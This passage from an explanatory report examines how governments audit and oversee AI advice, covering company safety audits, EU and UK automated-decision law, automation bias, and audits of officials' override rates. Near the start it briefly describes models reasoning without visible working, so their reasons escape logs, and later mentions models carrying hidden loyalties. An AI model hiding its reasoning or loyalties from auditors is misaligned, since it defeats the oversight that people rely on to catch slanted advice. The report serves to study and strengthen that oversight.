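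Auditors often read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but this is also becoming less informative. The Chinese report describes an experiment in which AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most. A model that can do this could also reach a recommendation for reasons that don't appear in any log.

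A sample of real cases from a department's own records is less vulnerable to these problems. The tool produced its answers in ordinary work, before anyone chose them for checking, and the auditor can judge whether they are right without trusting the tool's reasoning. A supplier's test results are therefore a poor substitute for a few hundred checks by the department that uses the tool.

### The auditors due by 31 December

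Six American companies promised to let outsiders check their safeguards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now represents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

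The companies set dates for these commitments in December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for the board committee to meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

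The auditors will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as the company intends. These measures cover the capabilities and alignment of its models, including the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or breaks into other systems. An auditor might find a hidden loyalty when assessing alignment, if the auditor looks for one and has enough access.

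The accord does not specify what auditors must test and carries no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs an auditing firm, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, because nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. She adds that an auditor might even assess controls it had helped to design. Her firm would profit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real.

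Even a rigorous audit of this kind would not cover most of what matters to an official who takes AI advice. The auditors' job does not include checking whether a chatbot is right about medical deductions, and they will not see a department's added instructions, its logs or the letters its staff sent. Their reports will go to the company's board, which may or may not share them with a government customer. Microsoft, whose Copilot helped displace Redbox in Britain, is not one of the six companies.

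A government could also rely on its own testers, provided they are independent of the politicians who use the systems. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI does this testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the centre found that a model gave slanted advice on a policy the White House favoured, its staff would have to report this to people with an interest in the result.

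## Rules: what law and guidance require of officials who use AI advice

Officials who act on an AI system's answers have legal duties. Most of these are based on the idea that a person should decide whether to act on the system's answer. In Europe, the oldest rule of this kind is in data protection law, and it applies only when a machine has made the decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

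Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This seems to leave out AI advisers, because an official makes the final decision.

In 2020, a Dutch court reviewed SyRI, a government system that combined personal records to flag possible benefit fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, report that the court thought a risk report significantly affected the person it named. But the court did not say whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered such reports.

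The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave a clearer answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

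The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

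Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

On this reasoning, an AI adviser may have made a decision even if an official signed it. If a benefits office refuses nearly every claim that a system marks as suspicious, the mark may be a decision. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

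It is uncertain how far the comparison extends. SCHUFA was a separate company, and the court was worried about a gap between the company that held the information and the bank that made the decision. An office that runs its own system can explain both the score and the refusal. The judgment also sets no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score. Frequent agreement with a system proves little by itself, because the advice may be good. The test is even harder to apply to summaries, since they make no recommendations that officials could be counted as following.

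### A duty to explain, and a British retreat

The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough.

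Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, British law now permits most solely automated decisions by default. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell people about it and let them respond to it, contest it and ask for human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a minister can define what is meaningful. Critics object that the test is ambiguous and rewards token involvement.

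The Act also limits the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to decisions that these safeguards cover. If a machine refuses someone a benefit, they can therefore demand an explanation of the system. They do not have this right if an official read the machine's recommendation and had a meaningful part in the refusal, even if the recommendation heavily influenced the decision. An office that wants to avoid explaining its software has a reason to add a reviewer and call the review meaningful.

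### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

In the March 2026 opinion for Open Rights Group, lawyers objected that the Home Office's two asylum tools filter what the decision-maker considers. This would matter in English law even if no court regarded a summary as a decision, because officials must take account of the relevant facts. Judges also expect especially careful scrutiny of asylum claims because a mistake can lead to someone's death. If a summary leaves out the arrest of a claimant's brother and the official refuses the claim without knowing about it, the refusal may be unlawful even though a person made it.

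The ministers answer that officials must read all the evidence themselves. That is a good answer if it happens in practice, so the dispute is largely about whether it does. The opinion is not legally binding, and a court would need evidence of what an official read, such as a record of which documents they opened and for how long.

The new British rules may help the Home Office less than they seem to. Their default permission does not cover decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, which are central to many asylum claims. If a court found that an official had no meaningful part in such a decision, stricter conditions would apply. British courts may also take the SCHUFA judgment into account, though they do not have to follow it.

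### Article 14 and automation bias

Under data protection law, it matters whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes many systems for asylum, education and public services. Suppliers must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

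Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The provision places the duty to counter that bias on the supplier, but they argue that offices using the system should share it. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, while the office controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect how carefully people check. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

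Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that suppliers will treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice. General warnings have had weak and mixed effects in experiments, so a notice could satisfy the wording of the Act without changing anyone's decisions. They would read the article as requiring measures that work, and they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research.

Such a duty would be difficult to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful official can make the same mistake. A claimant would probably need an expert to look for a pattern, such as timestamps showing that an official approved long files within seconds. On questions of fairness, the parties may not agree on what the right decision would have been.

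The Act mentions overreliance but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice, which Californian caseworkers in the food stamp experiment often made. A family that wrongly loses its benefits is harmed just as much if the official overruled the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think legislators may have accepted some human mistakes to keep people in control. This could encourage suppliers to build systems that make officials too sceptical.

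The AI Act exempts certain systems on the high-risk list from these duties if they pose no significant risk, including some that only perform a preparatory task. Suppliers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. The supplier of a summary tool might claim this exemption, although the CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a mere preparatory step. Complying with the AI Act would also not settle whether a system complies with data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA judgment to mean that an output that decisively shapes the result can still be an automated decision when a trained person oversees it.

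None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. An EU amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

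*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. It also softens a duty that covers all AI systems. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support their learning.

### What an official must do before relying on an answer

Until these duties apply, officials rely heavily on guidance for how to check an answer. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and says people should validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. This wording does not specify what validating an answer involves.

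Irish departments give different instructions, according to ministers' answers that The Irish Times collected. The Department of Health requires a risk assessment and an approved business case before generative AI is used for official work. The Department of Enterprise allows it for research and for "supporting decision making", but holds staff fully responsible for the output.

Two sets of guidance from 2026 are more specific about checking. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) gives policymakers five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026) sets out AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots to inform policy. These guidelines do not cover systems that decide individual welfare or immigration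 cases.

| Guidance | What to check | Who is responsible | What to record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Department of Enterprise | Whether the output is correct and fit for use | The staff who use it | Any significant use of generative AI |
| Ireland's Department for Children | Any material that AI helps to draft | – | Any use of AI to generate content |
| CRAFT principles | Information against original sources, and who or what the model has left out | A named person for each decision | Where and how AI contributed, in more detail if it affected the substance |
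| AlgorithmWatch's guidelines | Facts, framing, priorities and missing options | A named owner, whose work a second person checks | What the owner accepted, challenged or changed |

The CRAFT principles would be enough for the question about travel costs, because the caseworker can look up the rule. Fourie and colleagues also want institutions to remain able to work without the model, which would protect them if a supplier changed or withdrew it.

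Checking sources is less useful when an answer favours one aim over another. Helming and Marsh give the example of an official who asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. One answer recommends charging drivers because this is efficient, and another recommends public transport because it serves people on every income. Both answers might be factually correct, so an official who checked only the facts would miss the difference in priorities.

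Under AlgorithmWatch's procedure, the official can list the affected groups and likely trade-offs before opening the chatbot, then mark anything added afterwards. The official tries prompts from different perspectives, asks for criticisms of the favoured option and consults human experts or other sources. A second person then reads a short record of what the official accepted and why, and sends the work back if the record doesn't show that the official seriously challenged the chatbot's answers.

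An official could still accept the first answer and make up the record later, but would at least have to name some alternatives. The procedure is better suited to a ministerial brief that takes a week than to a benefits decision that takes ten minutes.

Some of the Irish rules restrict the use of AI more tightly in writing documents than in the thinking behind them. The public expenditure department allows AI for initial background research but not for writing material that goes into memoranda for the government. A civil servant could therefore let a chatbot choose the options and then write the memorandum about them without AI.

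### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that rules like these can do harm even when officials follow them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded from the research available at the time that people could not reliably provide the oversight these policies called for.

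Later experiments suggest that this was somewhat too pessimistic. People with good evidence can often tell right advice from wrong, though seldom well enough to improve on a very accurate adviser. Green's second criticism would apply even if people were better at checking. He argued that a promise of human oversight makes a poor tool look safe enough to buy, and then shifts the blame from those who bought it to those who use it.

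In his example from Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the way the police had investigated, though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

Green found a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if a score does change sentences, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do so, even though judges have discretion.

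Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. They would have to show that the task is suitable for an algorithm, that the tool is reliable, and that it improves its intended users' decisions in experiments. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, even if officials supervised them well.

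This would have exposed some weak tools early, but it would also be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) says that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Full public review might be manageable for the 445, but hardly for every tool that drafts letters.

A further difficulty is that no test can cover everything officials might ask of a general-purpose chatbot. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that the same model can draft an email or summarise a witness statement, and that officials can put it to a new use just by writing a prompt. They recommend pausing operational police use until there is adequate evidence, and using simpler technology wherever that is enough.

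Their argument is strongest for a chatbot that every official can use for any task. A department can still restrict a system to one task and test it on that task, as researchers did with questions about food stamps. But Relins and Birks warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another, so a good score on food stamp questions would be weak evidence of how well a system handles witness statements.

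### Auditing the people who check

Another reply to Green is to keep human oversight but measure whether it works. Caputo proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations. Auditors would look for approvals that came too quickly for any real check, and for officials who never override the system or seem to do so at random. In the most serious cases, officials would have to write their own reasons rather than click to accept.

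Override rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose an adviser is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and two officials each override it 50 times. One overrides the 50 wrong answers and makes 1,000 right decisions. The other picks cases at random, corrects two or three wrong answers, reverses 47 or 48 right ones, and ends up with about 905 right decisions. Their override rates are identical, so auditors also have to establish the right answer in a sample of cases.

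Auditors can learn more from an official who never overrides the advice, provided there are enough cases. An official who catches 60% of this adviser's mistakes will override at least 3% of its advice. Such an official has about a 40% chance of overriding nothing in 30 cases, but less than a 5% chance in 100. Auditors therefore have reason to look more closely at someone with no overrides in 100 cases, though that person may have received a batch of easy cases.

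Setting a target for how often officials override AI advice would do harm, because they could meet it by rejecting good advice. Green noted that European and British guidance had already created a similar incentive by warning that a decision could count as solely automated if officials agreed with the advice very often.

Caputo would also require American agencies to keep a dossier on each significant system, recording how the agency tested the system, how the system has changed, and whether the officials who review its output use their discretion in practice. If an update substantially changed the outcomes, the agency would have to notify the public and explain the expected effects. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had verified that the agency met set standards, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit".

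Green's objection could also apply to the dossier. An agency might point to its dossier as it once pointed to its human reviewer, and a court that can't judge the technology might accept a weak audit. Caputo answers that claimants could use the dossier against the agency, for example by showing that the agency had missed a bias or ignored a known fault. A claimant with a lawyer and an expert might manage this, but a family that has just lost its food stamps probably could not, unless an inspector or a legal charity brought the case for everyone the fault had affected.
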